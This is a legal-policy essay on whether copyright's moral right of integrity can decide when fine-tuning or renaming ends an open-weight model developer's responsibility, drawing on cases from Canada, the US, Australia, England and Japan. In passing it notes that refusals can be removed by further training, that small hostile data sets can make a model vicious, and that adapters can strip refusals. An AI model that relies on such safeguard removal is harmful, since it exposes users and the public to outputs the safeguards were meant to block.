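# When fine-tuning ends the original developer's responsibility for an AI model

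## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and the author's right of integrity

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The organisation that trained and released it is the original developer, and anyone who alters it is a modifier. Because modifiers work on their own copies, the resulting derivative model can behave in ways the original developer never intended and may never hear about. If a derivative model causes an injury, a regulatory breach or embarrassment for the company whose name it carries, a court or regulator may have to decide whether it is still the original developer's model.

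Copyright law has recognised a right of integrity for about a century. In many legal systems, this right lets authors object to changes that harm their honour or reputation. For example, a novelist who sells the film rights to a book might object if the film turns the story into something the novelist finds shameful. Judges who apply the right have to decide which changes go too far, and their reasoning may offer a test for altered AI models. However, a developer would use the test to disclaim responsibility for the altered model, rather than to oppose the alteration as an author would.

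### Weights and the ways to change them

The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as the numerical parameters inside a model that help determine its output. A large language model has billions of them. During training, the model makes predictions, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Everything the model learns is stored in the same weights, including its grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse requests for weapons instructions.

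The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights gives up that control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, points out that a developer cannot recall a released model and that users can get round its safeguards by further training or carefully worded prompts. According to the law firm Reed Smith, in *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content?*, many closed providers also promise to cover customers sued by copyright owners over the model's output, usually on condition that the customer leaves the built-in filters on. Open-weight licences typically disclaim all liability.

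In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), Hacker and Holweg rank the ways of customising a model. At the lowest level, the modifier only writes instructions or adjusts a setting such as "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. The next level is retrieval, in which the model consults a chosen set of documents before it answers. None of these methods changes the model's weights, but they can still change the output a great deal. Hacker and Holweg cite the example of Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot whose behaviour quickly deteriorated under the influence of its users.

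Fine-tuning resumes training on new data, which changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In a variant, another AI system judges the answers.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular and inexpensive form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. A modifier can therefore change a model's behaviour by training very few numbers, so the size of the intervention may be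 a poor guide to the size of its effect.

Heavy further training uses the same methods on a much larger scale. The modifier may train the model on an enormous new body of text or code, at a cost closer to that of building a model, until much of what the model can do comes from this second round of training.

Hacker and Holweg put distillation at the top of their ranking. In distillation, a new, usually smaller model learns to mimic the answers of an existing one. The new model may behave much like the original without inheriting any of its weights, whereas a fine-tuned model can keep nearly all of the original's weights and behave quite differently. Anyone writing a rule about responsibility therefore has to specify whether it depends on inherited weights or on similar behavior.

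### Character and capability

A model's capabilities are what it can do, such as write working software or explain a chemical synthesis. Its character is what it consistently values, refuses and brings up unprompted. Two models with the same capabilities can differ in character, so one may refuse to explain a synthesis that the other would explain.

Fine-tuning can change a model's knowledge without much changing its behavior, or the reverse. Training on a factory's repair records may add knowledge of repair work while leaving the model's behavior the same, and training that removes refusals may leave its knowledge intact. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart, because a model that always declines questions about explosives looks to an ordinary user just like a model that has no knowledge of them.

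Some rules classify models by capability alone. NTIA's glossary takes its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. The definition covers large models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so, regardless of their safeguards. That is sensible for a government worried about weapons, but it puts a model that refuses dangerous requests in the same class as a copy that complies. That kind of difference matters more under the integrity right.

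### Moral rights under the Berne Convention

The Berne Convention of 1886 is the main international treaty on copyright. Its Article 6bis, added in 1928, covers moral rights, which protect an author's personal tie to a work rather than the income from it. The authentic text, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, grants two such rights. The right of attribution lets authors claim authorship of their work. The right of integrity lets them object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of it, or other derogatory action in relation to it, that would be "prejudicial to his honor or reputation".

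The integrity right thus requires both an act and a harm. Even a sweeping alteration falls outside the article if it does not damage the author's reputation, while a small one may fall within it if it makes the author look ridiculous. According to WIPO's 1978 commentary, the *Guide to the Berne Convention*, the drafters added the phrase about other derogatory action in 1948 to emphasise that an author's reputation can suffer from more than changes to the work. By analogy, a modifier who changes none of a model's weights but gives it degrading instructions might still commit the kind of act the article covers.

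The guide calls the formula "very elastic" and accepts that it leaves courts a good deal of latitude in deciding how much change is too much. Its main example is adaptation. Someone who turns a novel into a play has to change it, so the novelist cannot insist on every line, but can demand protection for the plot and the main features of the characters against changes that would alter the nature of the work or its basic message. The guide also imagines an adaptor who gives a serious text a slightly pornographic twist, and it leaves the author to decide whether that ruins the author's reputation or suits the work to a later age. Applied to AI, a test of this sort would depend more on how a modification affected the model's nature than on how many weights it changed.

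Two other features of moral rights are relevant to open-weight models. Authors keep these rights after selling the copyright, and some countries do not let them waive the rights at all, so permission to use a work does not automatically permit every alteration. The right of attribution also lets authors refuse to have their name put on a work that is not theirs.

The convention leaves the means of redress to each country, and these differ widely. French law even lets authors recall a work if they change their point of view, as *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. US protection extends mainly to certain works of visual art, under a 1990 statute, and *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that US courts have rejected attempts to build a general attribution right out of trademark law. According to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), the European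 Union's two main copyright directives regulate only economic rights and leave moral rights to national legislation. An argument based on the integrity right would therefore carry more legal weight in France than in the United States.

### Three meanings of responsibility

To ask when fine-tuning ends the original developer's responsibility is to ask three things at once, and the answers need not agree.

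Liability for harm concerns who a court decides must pay for an injury or loss. Regulatory duty concerns tasks that the law requires whether or not anyone is harmed, such as testing a model, documenting it and reporting on its risks. Authorship concerns whose name the model may carry and whose choices its behaviour reflects.

Hacker and Holweg distinguish liability from regulatory duty but argue that the same threshold should trigger both. Under their proposal, anyone who changes a model substantially enough to become its new provider under the EU AI Act would also become its new manufacturer in product liability law. The existing test for such a change relies on the computing power used. A single threshold would make the law easier to follow. Hacker and Holweg would still simplify compliance for small firms, but leave those firms' liability unchanged.

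Hacker and Holweg also propose a way of tracing fault. They regard every output as the joint product of the original developer and the customiser. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, testers can run it on the same task, and if it behaves well under standard conditions, it is reasonable to blame the customisation. This is a good test of what caused the behaviour, but it cannot settle liability alone, because a base model might pass every test even though its developer knew that others could make it dangerous in an afternoon. Hacker and Holweg partly allow for this by making liability depend on what the developer could foresee, and by keeping the developer liable in some cases where it failed to warn of known limitations.

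Authorship is the sense of responsibility that the integrity right concerns most directly, and it gets less attention in the AI literature. A developer might no longer count as a model's author and still owe compensation for harm it causes. If a stranger rebuilds a car beyond recognition, the manufacturer can fairly say that the result is not its car, but it can still be at fault for the brakes it fitted.

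### An argument that changes sides

Authors use the integrity right against the person who altered the work. CIPIL, Cambridge University's centre for intellectual property law, recounts how a Toronto shopping centre tied ribbons round the necks of Michael Snow's sculpted geese. Snow sued the centre's owners and managers, and the ribbons had to come off.

An AI developer would more often need the same reasoning as a defence. Someone injured by the derivative model would sue, and the developer would reply that the modifier had distorted the model so badly that it was no longer the developer's. The claimant altered nothing and may not know that a modifier exists. When a wronged author wins with this argument, the work is put right, but if the developer won with it, the injured person would lose a defendant, quite possibly the only one able to pay damages.

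Authors and developers also have different incentives. An author who complains of distortion usually wants to keep the work and have it restored. A developer facing a claim for damages wants to disown the model, which gives it a strong incentive to describe a modest change as a mutilation. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has also invited changes, whereas Snow never agreed to any. For these reasons, decisions on the integrity right can help to show when a work has lost its identity, but they cannot show that the loss should defeat a third party's claim.

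Fine-tuning can sometimes harm the original developer, much as altering a work can harm its author. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a malicious actor who fine-tunes an open image model on illegal material, then sells access to it while claiming to serve the unmodified original. The original developer may suffer reputational or legal damage for pictures its own model would not have produced. Its complaint against the modifier would closely resemble an author's.

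No court is known to have applied the integrity right to an AI model. One obstacle is that the right belongs to authors of protected works, and model weights may not be protected works. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that generative AI companies probably own no rights in their models at all. A Chinese ruling lends some support to this view. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters, and a rival used the model's architecture and parameters without permission. Douyin won under unfair competition law, not copyright law, as the National Law Review reported in *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The dispute was about copying, and no one had complained of distortion.

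In the closest European case, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 in a suit by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had also complained that ChatGPT attributed garbled lyrics to the original songwriters. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, this was the only part of the claim that failed. Accounts of the reason differ. The law firm MME (2026) reports that the alterations did not seriously infringe the writers' rights, while JUVE Patent, in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, reports that the judges found no false attribution of altered lyrics. OpenAI has appealed, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. Either way, the authors in that case were songwriters whose lyrics the model had garbled, so the court did not need to decide whether a model can itself be a distorted work.

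The integrity right therefore offers a way to reason about AI models, but developers cannot yet rely on it for legal protection.

### Five modifications

The five modifications below differ in how much the modifier does and in how much the model changes as a result.

| Modification | What the modifier does | Change to the weights | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Writes standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | None | A new persona or task, for as long as the instructions stay |
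| Industrial fine-tuning | Trains the model on ordinary company data | Usually small | More skill in one field, much the same character |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Trains the model on a small, harmful data set | Usually small | Hostility on subjects the data never touched |
| Refusal removal | Trains the model to comply where it used to decline | Usually small | Similar capabilities, no refusals |
| Renamed model | Trains the model heavily and sells it under a new name | Large | New skills and perhaps a new character |

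It is hard to say whose behaviour the public sees while a system prompt is in place, even though this looks like the easiest case because anyone can delete the prompt and get the original model back.

Industrial fine-tuning can lead a model to do serious harm without changing its character. Hacker and Holweg imagine a model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime after being fine-tuned on data that happens to include several news reports of misconduct at one organisation. The model has learned a false association from data the modifier chose, but it has not become malicious. If the original developer escapes liability here, it must be for a reason other than distortion.

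Fine-tuning on a small data set can drastically change a model's character and make it vicious. Experimenters have produced such models, and a modifier could do so by accident. The developer can argue that the model's original character is gone. An injured person can reply that the model was already fragile when the developer released it, since so little data could make it vicious.

When someone removes a model's refusals, the developer has a strong complaint of distortion, because the refusals were put there deliberately. But developers know that people do this, and according to NTIA's glossary, users of open models can remove superficial safeguards. The more foreseeable the modification, the harder it is for the developer to treat the result as someone else's work.

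Renaming a model hides the original developer's name from the public, and sometimes any sign of where the model came from. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, without crediting it, and that Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original licence file. Buyers of such a product have no reason to blame a developer they have never heard of, even for a fault that was already in the weights that developer released.

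## Court decisions on when an alteration distorts a work

Courts have decided few cases on the integrity right. In these, judges usually consider how much of the work changed, whether the change affected its core, whether the public would blame the author and whether the author had agreed. The amount of change is the easiest to measure but does not predict the result well. A rapper won a case over about ten seconds of altered sound, while a writer lost even though a publisher had printed parts of his story in the wrong order.

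### How much of the work changed

Michael Snow's sculpture *Flight Stop* consisted of 60 geese hung from the ceiling of Toronto's Eaton Centre. Snow supervised the hanging, and a plaque named him as the artist. For Christmas 1982, the centre added large red ribbons to the geese without asking him. According to CIPIL, the centre also planned to put the beribboned goose on posters, shopping bags and banners. Snow complained repeatedly before he sued. He was content to let the advertising campaign continue if the centre removed the ribbons from the geese.

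In *Snow v. The Eaton Centre Ltd. et al*, Judge O'Brien (1982) found that ribbons the centre had added to a sculpture distorted or modified the work, even though they could be removed in a morning, and ordered the centre to remove them. A slight, reversible change can therefore count as distortion even if it leaves the original intact.

The American television network ABC made a much bigger change to the work of Monty Python, the British comedy group. In 1975 ABC agreed to show six half-hour programmes, which the group had made for the BBC, as two ninety-minute specials. The first special left out 24 of the original 90 minutes, or about 27 per cent. Some of the cuts made room for advertisements. ABC said that others removed offensive or obscene material, though the words removed included some as mild as "hell" and "damn". The group saw a tape of the first special in late November and sued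 before the second went out.

In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), a federal appeals court ordered a preliminary injunction barring ABC from repeating its edited Monty Python broadcasts until a full trial. Judge Lumbard, who wrote the main opinion, thought the group likely to prove that ABC had infringed the copyright in the scripts by editing the programmes more than its licence allowed. He also thought it likely to prove that presenting a mutilated version as Monty Python's own work was false attribution under the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute. Lumbard relied especially on the cuts being substantial, and accepted that a broadcaster may make small changes to suit its own style or standards.

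In the Australian case *Perez & Ors v Fernandez*, federal magistrate Driver (2012) upheld a complaint about a far shorter change. The American rapper Pitbull, whose surname is Perez, had recorded a spoken greeting to promote an Australian tour that did not go ahead. Jaime Fernandez, a Perth disc jockey who had helped to organise the tour, replaced a prominent Spanish phrase in Pitbull's song *Bon, Bon* with the greeting. The new passage, about ten seconds long, made it sound as though Pitbull had written the song about Fernandez. Fernandez streamed this version from his website for about a month and played it in nightclubs. Driver found that this was a material distortion or alteration and awarded Pitbull A$10,000 for the breach of his moral rights.

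An author can also lose a claim over a large change. In the Canadian case of *Prise de parole v. Guérin* (1995), a publisher had printed extracts from an author's story. Copibec's *Author's right of integrity* reports that the extracts left out subplots and context, and Caslon's *Moral Rights Cases* adds that they appeared in the wrong order, which changed the plot. The court acknowledged the author's frustration, but he lost because nobody had ridiculed him and he had heard no complaints from readers.

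### Whether the change reached the core

The judges in *Gilliam* watched the edited and unedited versions of one of the specials. They found that the cuts sometimes removed a sketch's climax and sometimes an essential part of its story. Lumbard called the result "a mere caricature" of the group's talents. If ABC had instead cut 24 minutes of title sequences and linking passages, the comedy might have survived, and the group would have had a weaker case.

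Snow's complaint also depended on what sort of work he had made. His flock was naturalistic, and he said the ribbons made it look ridiculous, like earrings on the Venus de Milo. According to CIPIL, three independent experts supported him and thought the sculpture now resembled a Christmas bauble. A few ribbons could do that much damage because realism was so important to the piece, whereas they might not have changed anything important about a flock of cartoon geese.

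For *Bon, Bon*, Driver looked to the customs of the genre. Pitbull's American attorney testified that a rap or hip-hop artist's reputation depends heavily on the other artists and DJs with whom the public associates him. Major artists would pay to appear with Pitbull, sometimes for as few as eight bars. In that market, ten seconds of apparent endorsement was a lot to take, though the same ten seconds added to a symphony might have been only an irritation or a joke.

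In the Australian case *McCallum v Projector Films Pty Ltd (Liability Hearing)*, Judge Shariff (2026) compared successive versions of a film to decide who was its "principal director". Projector Films had hired Stephen McCallum to direct *Never Get Busted!*, a documentary about Barry Cooper, a former narcotics officer in Texas. David Ngo, a co-owner of the company, later re-edited the material and claimed a directing credit that outranked McCallum's. The judge watched a series of cuts made over several years.

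The December 2021 rough cut of the first episode ran for 67 minutes. Ngo's March 2022 cut ran for 72 minutes, opened with a new montage and moved Cooper's childhood later. Shariff acknowledged this work but found that the new version told the same story with the same look and feel. Ngo counted as a director, but McCallum was the only principal director because he had been the main person in charge of turning the idea into a film.

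Shariff was deciding who deserved a credit and did not have to decide whether Ngo had distorted anything. The method could still be useful for AI models, because a modifier may put months of skilled work into a derivative model while the original developer's choices still determine how it behaves. An assessor would have to compare the versions as a whole to tell whether this had happened, because the number of changes or the hours spent on them would not show it.

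An AI model's character is the nearest equivalent of a work's core. A court would need evidence of that character before anyone modified the model. A developer that had published test results and a description of the behaviour it intended would be in a much better position than one that first described the model's character after a claim arrived.

### Who decides whether the author suffers

Courts differ on whose opinion counts in deciding whether a change harms the author's honour or reputation. The Eaton Centre wanted O'Brien to treat Snow's claim like one for libel, but he held that the statute gave authors greater rights than libel law does. He thought the test left room for the author's own judgment, provided it was "reasonably arrived at". The centre had offered the opinion of a well-known artist who found the ribbons inoffensive and thought no less of Snow. O'Brien noted the disagreement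 but found Snow's concern reasonable because other respected artists shared it.

This test is subjective because it starts from what the author believes, though that belief must be reasonable. An objective test requires harm that people other than the author can confirm. According to *Waszul, Wiseau, and Moral Rights on the Internet* (Polataiko and Cheng, 2020), Canadian courts have moved towards the objective test since *Snow*. An author in Canada now needs both a sincere belief in the harm and outside evidence of it, such as the opinion of experts or the public.

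Claimants often lack outside evidence of harm to their reputations. Polataiko and Cheng describe a 2019 class action against Afterlife, a website that copied obituaries and sold advertisements for flowers and virtual candles beside them. One woman who had written her father's obituary was mortified that people might think she was profiting from his death. The court accepted that the obituary writers felt harmed, but their moral rights claim failed because they had no objective evidence of damage to their reputations.

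Tommy Wiseau lost a similar claim in 2020 over *The Room*, a film he directed that is often described as the worst ever made. He argued that a documentary had distorted his film by using poor-quality clips. The judge found no evidence that the picture quality had hurt his reputation, and noted that portraying him as the maker of a terrible movie was nothing new.

Since 1988, Canadian law has presumed harm when someone distorts, mutilates or modifies a painting, sculpture or engraving. Snow would therefore no longer have to prove that the ribbons harmed him, although a novelist or programmer would still have to prove harm from a change to their work.

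English judges also require proof of harm. In *Pasterfield v Denham* (1999), Judge Overend held that distortion or mutilation gives an author a claim only if it prejudices the author's honour or reputation. Judge Lewison cited that decision four years later in a dispute over a track of garage, a style of British dance music. The record company Warner had put the track on a compilation album with a rap added, and the track's originator complained of derogatory treatment.

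According to *Confetti Records & Others v Warner Music UK Ltd*, a case note by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, Lewison held that only expert evidence could explain what the words of the rap meant. The complaint failed because the claimants had not proved the words' meaning or shown any harm to the author's reputation. A rap that changes the whole sound of a track might well harm the track's author, but the court would not assume that it did.

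Driver was more generous to the author. Under the Australian statute, Pitbull had to show that the treatment of his song was of a prejudicial kind, but not that his reputation had actually fallen. Driver presumed the prejudice and did not ask for evidence from members of the public, though the attorney had given evidence about how reputations work in hip-hop and why this association was unwelcome.

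Polataiko and Cheng want Canadian courts to give more weight to the author's own view of whether an alteration distorts the work, as long as that view is reasonable. They have in mind people like Yarek Waszul, an illustrator whose drawing a US congressman turned into an inflammatory meme. Waszul had little to gain by exaggerating his distress, but an AI developer trying to escape a claim for damages would have much more to gain by exaggerating, so the objective test is safer to apply to fine-tuning.

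The side-by-side testing that Hacker and Holweg propose should also make the evidence easier to collect for a model than for a sculpture. It would reveal weak complaints like Wiseau's, because a developer whose original model was already rude or reckless can hardly blame a modifier for damaging its reputation.

### Whether the public will blame the author

Authors usually object to an altered work because other people will think they wrote the altered version. Lumbard explained that viewers can judge the writer only by the final version, so the writer suffers for the broadcaster's cuts. ABC was giving Monty Python its first national network audience in the United States. Many of those viewers did not know the group and might never watch it again if the specials put them off.

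The programmes credited Monty Python accurately in the sense that the group had written and performed them. Lumbard held that even a technically true description can breach the Lanham Act if it creates a false impression of where a product comes from. By that reasoning, a company could mislead the public by correctly stating that its product runs on a well-known model without saying that it had drastically altered the model.

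Judge Gurfein agreed that ABC should lose, but wrote separately about the trademark ground. He thought the Lanham Act dealt with mislabelling, not artistic integrity. In his view, if ABC had made clear that Monty Python did not approve of its version, there would have been no false description and so no breach of the Act. The trial judge had ordered ABC to broadcast a notice in which the group dissociated itself from the second special, but the appeals court suspended that order, and ABC only had to announce that it had edited the programme.

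Gurfein's solution would suit derivative models and be easy to apply. A clear statement that the original developer did not make or approve the changes would correct most mistaken blame. It would not repair the work, though, and Gurfein accepted that an author who still objected to the distortion would need another legal basis for the claim. US courts have since resisted using trademark law in this way, so the copyright ground in *Gilliam* is now more dependable than the trademark ground.

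An altered work can also harm its author when listeners aren't deceived. Driver considered two groups of likely listeners to *Bon, Bon*. People hearing the song for the first time would assume that Pitbull had written the greeting into it. Fans who knew both men and their legal dispute over the cancelled tour would realize he hadn't, and would hear the song as mockery of Pitbull. Driver found the change prejudicial in both cases.

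The same may be true of a model retrained to produce abuse. Some users would believe that the original developer had built it that way, while others would know that it had been altered and enjoy the developer's embarrassment. A disclaimer would help correct the first group's mistake but do little about the second group's enjoyment.

The exact wording of a credit can also matter. The version of *Never Get Busted!* screened at the Sundance Film Festival named McCallum as "Director" but said that Ngo had "Written and Directed" it. Shariff held that the wording and order of the credits presented Ngo as the principal director, which infringed McCallum's right of attribution and his right not to have someone else falsely named in his place. In *McCallum v Projector Films Pty Ltd (Liability Orders)*, Shariff (2026) later required a "Directed by Stephen McCallum" credit on its own card, in lettering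 no smaller than on any other single-person card.

Mallesons' *McCallum v Projector Films* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that similar reasoning could apply to the "about" pages of software. A model's name and published description serve much the same purpose as film credits. They could easily mislead a reader about who was responsible for the model's behaviour, even if the page named every company involved.

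### Whether the author agreed

ABC argued that Monty Python had consented to the cuts. Its claimed permission rested on a series of contracts between the group and the BBC, the BBC and the distributor Time-Life, and Time-Life and ABC. The BBC's agreement with the group allowed it to make minor changes to a script before recording, and more serious ones only after following a set procedure, but gave it no right to alter a finished programme. The BBC nevertheless gave Time-Life permission to edit for advertisements and censorship. Lumbard held that the BBC could not pass on a right it did not have, so ABC's permission to edit appeared to be invalid.

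ABC also argued that anyone who sells a programme to American commercial television must expect cuts. Lumbard rejected this because American stations, including commercial ones, had always shown Monty Python's programmes whole, and the group and its representatives had repeatedly asked for assurances that ABC would do the same.

An open-weight developer could not easily argue, as Monty Python did, that it had not authorised the changes, because it has usually invited them through its licence. A modifier who ignored a licence term forbidding particular uses would be closer to ABC's position. A developer that had set no limits would struggle to show that a modifier had exceeded what the licence allowed.

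The dispute over the garage track shows that permission can be hard to take back. Confetti, the label that owned the track, had signed deal terms marked "subject to contract", so they did not yet bind anyone. It then sent Warner the track and an invoice. Warner mixed the album in February 2002 and had also paid to manufacture it by the time Confetti's complaint surfaced in late March.

In the judgment, which The National Archives publishes, Lewison held that Confetti had made an offer by sending the track with the invoice, that Warner had accepted it by using the track, and that Confetti was too late to withdraw it. The ruling applied English contract law to one set of dealings, but a developer that tried to cancel a permissive licence after others had built products on its weights could expect to face the same argument.

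McCallum's contract went further than a permission to edit. *Who calls "Action" on credits?* (Webb and Manansala, 2026) reports that it had him "waive all moral or other similar rights" in the documentary, worldwide and in perpetuity. No Australian court had ruled directly on whether such a blanket waiver is effective. Shariff held that it is not, at least for moral rights under Australian law.

Shariff reasoned that moral rights cannot be waived unless a statute expressly allows it, because they are personal to the author. Parliament had instead accommodated commerce by letting authors consent in writing to acts that would otherwise infringe. The consent may cover all acts or omissions for a film, but must specify them for most other works. Those rules would have no purpose if authors could give up their rights wholesale.

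Projector Films then argued that the waiver should count as a general consent. Shariff rejected this too, because the clause was worded as giving up the rights altogether, and its next sentence separately consented to material alterations. Shariff left open whether McCallum had waived his rights by his conduct, and whether it would be unfair to let him rely on them after behaving as if he would not, because nobody had argued either point. Mallesons warns against applying the decision too readily to works other than films, because the rules on consent differ for those works.

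A licence that lets anyone modify a model looks more like consent to alterations than a surrender of all moral rights. If Australian law protected model weights as a work, their authors might still argue that permission to make "any modification" was too vague to bind them. That argument would be awkward for a developer that had advertised the freedom to modify as a reason to use its model.

An author who consents to a change loses the right to bring an integrity claim over it, but does not become the person who made it. McCallum had consented in writing to material alterations of his film and still won the dispute over the credit. Similarly, a developer that permits fine-tuning may have no complaint against the modifier but still be right that the modifier created the model's new character. That would not settle whether the developer owes an injured person compensation.

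### Reputation and injury

There is little case law. 5RB notes a shortage of successful moral rights claims in the United Kingdom, and Mallesons describes substantive decisions in Australia as rare. Some of the leading cases were also decided early in the proceedings. In *Gilliam*, the court decided only that Monty Python would probably win at trial. In *Snow*, O'Brien had no earlier decisions on the Canadian provision to follow, and he gave his reasons for the order in nine short paragraphs.

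The results also depended heavily on the facts of each case. Driver found that Fernandez had given untruthful evidence and had altered the song partly as revenge for the cancelled tour. This motive counted against him when he argued that he had acted reasonably. A disc jockey who had made the same edit as a clumsy tribute might have had a better defence. By analogy, someone who deliberately makes a model vicious to embarrass its developer would be in a weaker position than someone who does so by accident, even if both models behaved identically.

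A company that sued in Australia would face a further obstacle because, as Shariff points out, only individuals can hold moral rights there. The researchers who built a model might try to bring a claim as its authors, but their employer could not.

The biggest gap is in the kind of harm, because no judge in these cases had to consider a viewer or listener whom the altered work had injured. Driver awarded Pitbull A$10,000 for distress, but did not accept that Pitbull's reputation had suffered any lasting damage. The copyright owners received a further A$2,312, based on the licence fees that Fernandez had not paid. Snow wanted the ribbons removed, and Monty Python wanted the broadcasts stopped.

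### The five modifications

The table applies the four considerations to the five example modifications. The answers assume a permissive licence and describe typical cases.

| Modification | How much changed | Did the core change? | Would the public blame the original developer? | Did the developer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No weights | Only while the prompt is in place | Yes, if its name is on the product | Yes |
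| Industrial fine-tuning | Little | Rarely | Possibly, but there is little to blame it for | Yes |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Little | Yes | Yes, if its name remains | To fine-tuning in general, though perhaps not to this use |
| Refusal removal | Little | Yes, if refusals were central to the design | Yes, if its name remains | Depends on the licence |
| Renamed model | A great deal | Perhaps | Unlikely | Yes, if the modifier kept to the licence |

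The system prompt is the closest match to Snow's ribbons because it is just as easy to remove. A prompt that made a well-known model insult its users could distort the model in O'Brien's sense, but most prompts do nothing like that. An instruction to answer only questions about train times is more like the small adjustments that Lumbard would allow a broadcaster.

A developer has the strongest claim of distortion when the fine-tuning is hostile, and very little to complain about when it is industrial. Like the ten seconds in *Bon, Bon*, a small data set can change what matters most about the work, and users who see the developer's name may blame it for the result. The developer would need evidence from before and after the change, and having given general permission to fine-tune would weaken its claim.

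Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals is harder to judge. A developer could compare the removal to cutting the climax from a sketch. This comparison is strongest when the developer had presented the model as one that declines dangerous requests. A court might reasonably conclude that the model's core had survived if the developer had promoted it mainly for coding and added a few refusals before release.

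The original developer of the renamed model would have the weakest integrity claim, even though that model may have changed more than any of the others, because buyers do not connect the developer with the model. A developer like Moonshot AI, which Cursor did not credit, has more reason to complain under the attribution right that its name is missing.

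## Court decisions on altered software, and whether the comparison with AI models holds

The ribbons in Snow's case and ABC's cuts changed what an audience could see, whereas fine-tuning changes stored numbers and usually leaves the code that runs the model unchanged. Courts in Japan and the European Union have ruled on that kind of change in disputes about video games, and the game companies won some of those disputes and lost others.

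### A personality made of numbers

The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment on a case where use of a memory card was held* (2001) required a company that sold ready-made numbers for a video game to compensate the game's maker for infringing its integrity right. The game was Konami's *Tokimeki Memorial*, a dating simulation in which the player plays a high school pupil who has three years to improve himself enough for a classmate to declare her love on graduation day.

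The program describes the pupil with nine visible parameters, including science, sports, appearance and stress, and three hidden ones that record what the girls think of him. According to the Osaka High Court (1999), which heard the case before it reached the Supreme Court, he starts as an ordinary boy, with 100 for physical condition but only 40 each for science and sports. Choices that raise some parameters lower others, so even a perfect player cannot make him excel at everything.

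Spec Computer imported a memory card called X-Terminator and sold 522 of them. The card held 13 sets of parameters that players could load into the console. The first set gave the pupil, within a week of his starting school, a score of 999 for everything except stress, which it set to zero, so girls who should have appeared only after he had improved himself appeared at once. The last two sets skipped to the week before graduation and all but guaranteed a happy ending.

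The Osaka judges reasoned that the girls have faces and expressions but the pupil never appears on screen, so his parameters portray him. Konami had used them to depict an average boy who works hard and ends up good at a few things, and the card turned him into a prodigy. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed, reasoning that the parameters expressed the pupil's personality and that the story unfolded as they changed. By replacing them, the card took the story beyond the range Konami had planned and so modified the game.

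This decision is the best precedent for a developer who says that fine-tuning has distorted its model's character. The court accepted that stored numbers can express a personality and that changing them can distort a work. But the numbers in the game were unlike a model's weights. A designer at Konami gave the pupil 40 for science to make him mediocre, and anyone can understand the number that way. AI developers don't choose the value of any particular weight, and no one can tell from a single weight how the model behaves.

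The Supreme Court also treated the game's images as the protected work. The parameters mattered because changing them altered the story shown in the images. A language model has no story, so its developer would have to persuade a court that the model's character is the developer's own expression.

Konami also complained that the card had ruined the "game balance", meaning the way progress in one area holds the player back in another. The Osaka court called that balance the most painstaking part of the designers' work but refused to protect it, because it was an idea for a game and not a creative expression. A court could reject a developer's complaint about losing its model's careful balance between helpfulness and caution for the same reason.

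The card also turned the pupil into a brilliant and handsome hero, which makes the result more surprising. Japan's Copyright Act forbids changes "contrary to the author's intention" and, unlike the Berne Convention, does not require harm to the author's honour or reputation. The Supreme Court therefore did not need to consider whether the card had harmed Konami's reputation. Under the Berne wording, Spec Computer could have argued that improving the hero did no such harm. The Japanese rule, read literally, would let a developer object to a derivative model that was better than the original in every way, so it is too broad to be a sensible test of when a model stops being its developer's product.

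### Why the seller was liable

Players, not Spec Computer, altered the game when they loaded the company's card at home. The Supreme Court still held the company liable because the card's only use was to modify the game and the company had sold it expecting people to use it that way. The court presumed that buyers had done so, and noted that the infringements would not have happened without the company's sales. Konami received 1,000,000 yen for the breach of its integrity right, but the Osaka court refused its request for apologies in two national newspapers.

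The nearest equivalent in AI is a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights that this kind of fine-tuning produces. A modifier can publish the adapter alone and leave each user to combine it with the model. If the adapter's only function is to remove the refusals from one particular model, its publisher is in much the same position as Spec Computer. The publisher of a general fine-tuning program is in a different position, because people use such programs for many purposes.

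Courts elsewhere have been more lenient towards sellers of such tools. *Galoob v Nintendo* (1992) concerned the Game Genie, a device that let players change Nintendo games. *Japanese copyright law on users* (2013) recounts that a US appeals court held that players who temporarily altered a game did not create a derivative work, although the same court distinguished that ruling in a later case. In the European dispute over Sony's games, both Sony and the European Commission wanted the court to find a way to hold the toolmaker liable for what players did. The court's adviser was sceptical, according to *How much protection for computer programs*, a commentary on his opinion from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer.

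### A game without a fixed story

About six weeks before the Osaka decision, the Tokyo High Court had rejected a similar complaint in *Koei, Ltd. vs Gijutsu Hyoronsha, Ltd* (1999), which concerned *Sangokushi III*, a strategy game about conquering ancient China. The game's roughly 500 ready-made kings and generals each had six abilities rated from 1 to 100. Players could add up to 68 characters of their own through a registration program, which rejected any rating above 100.

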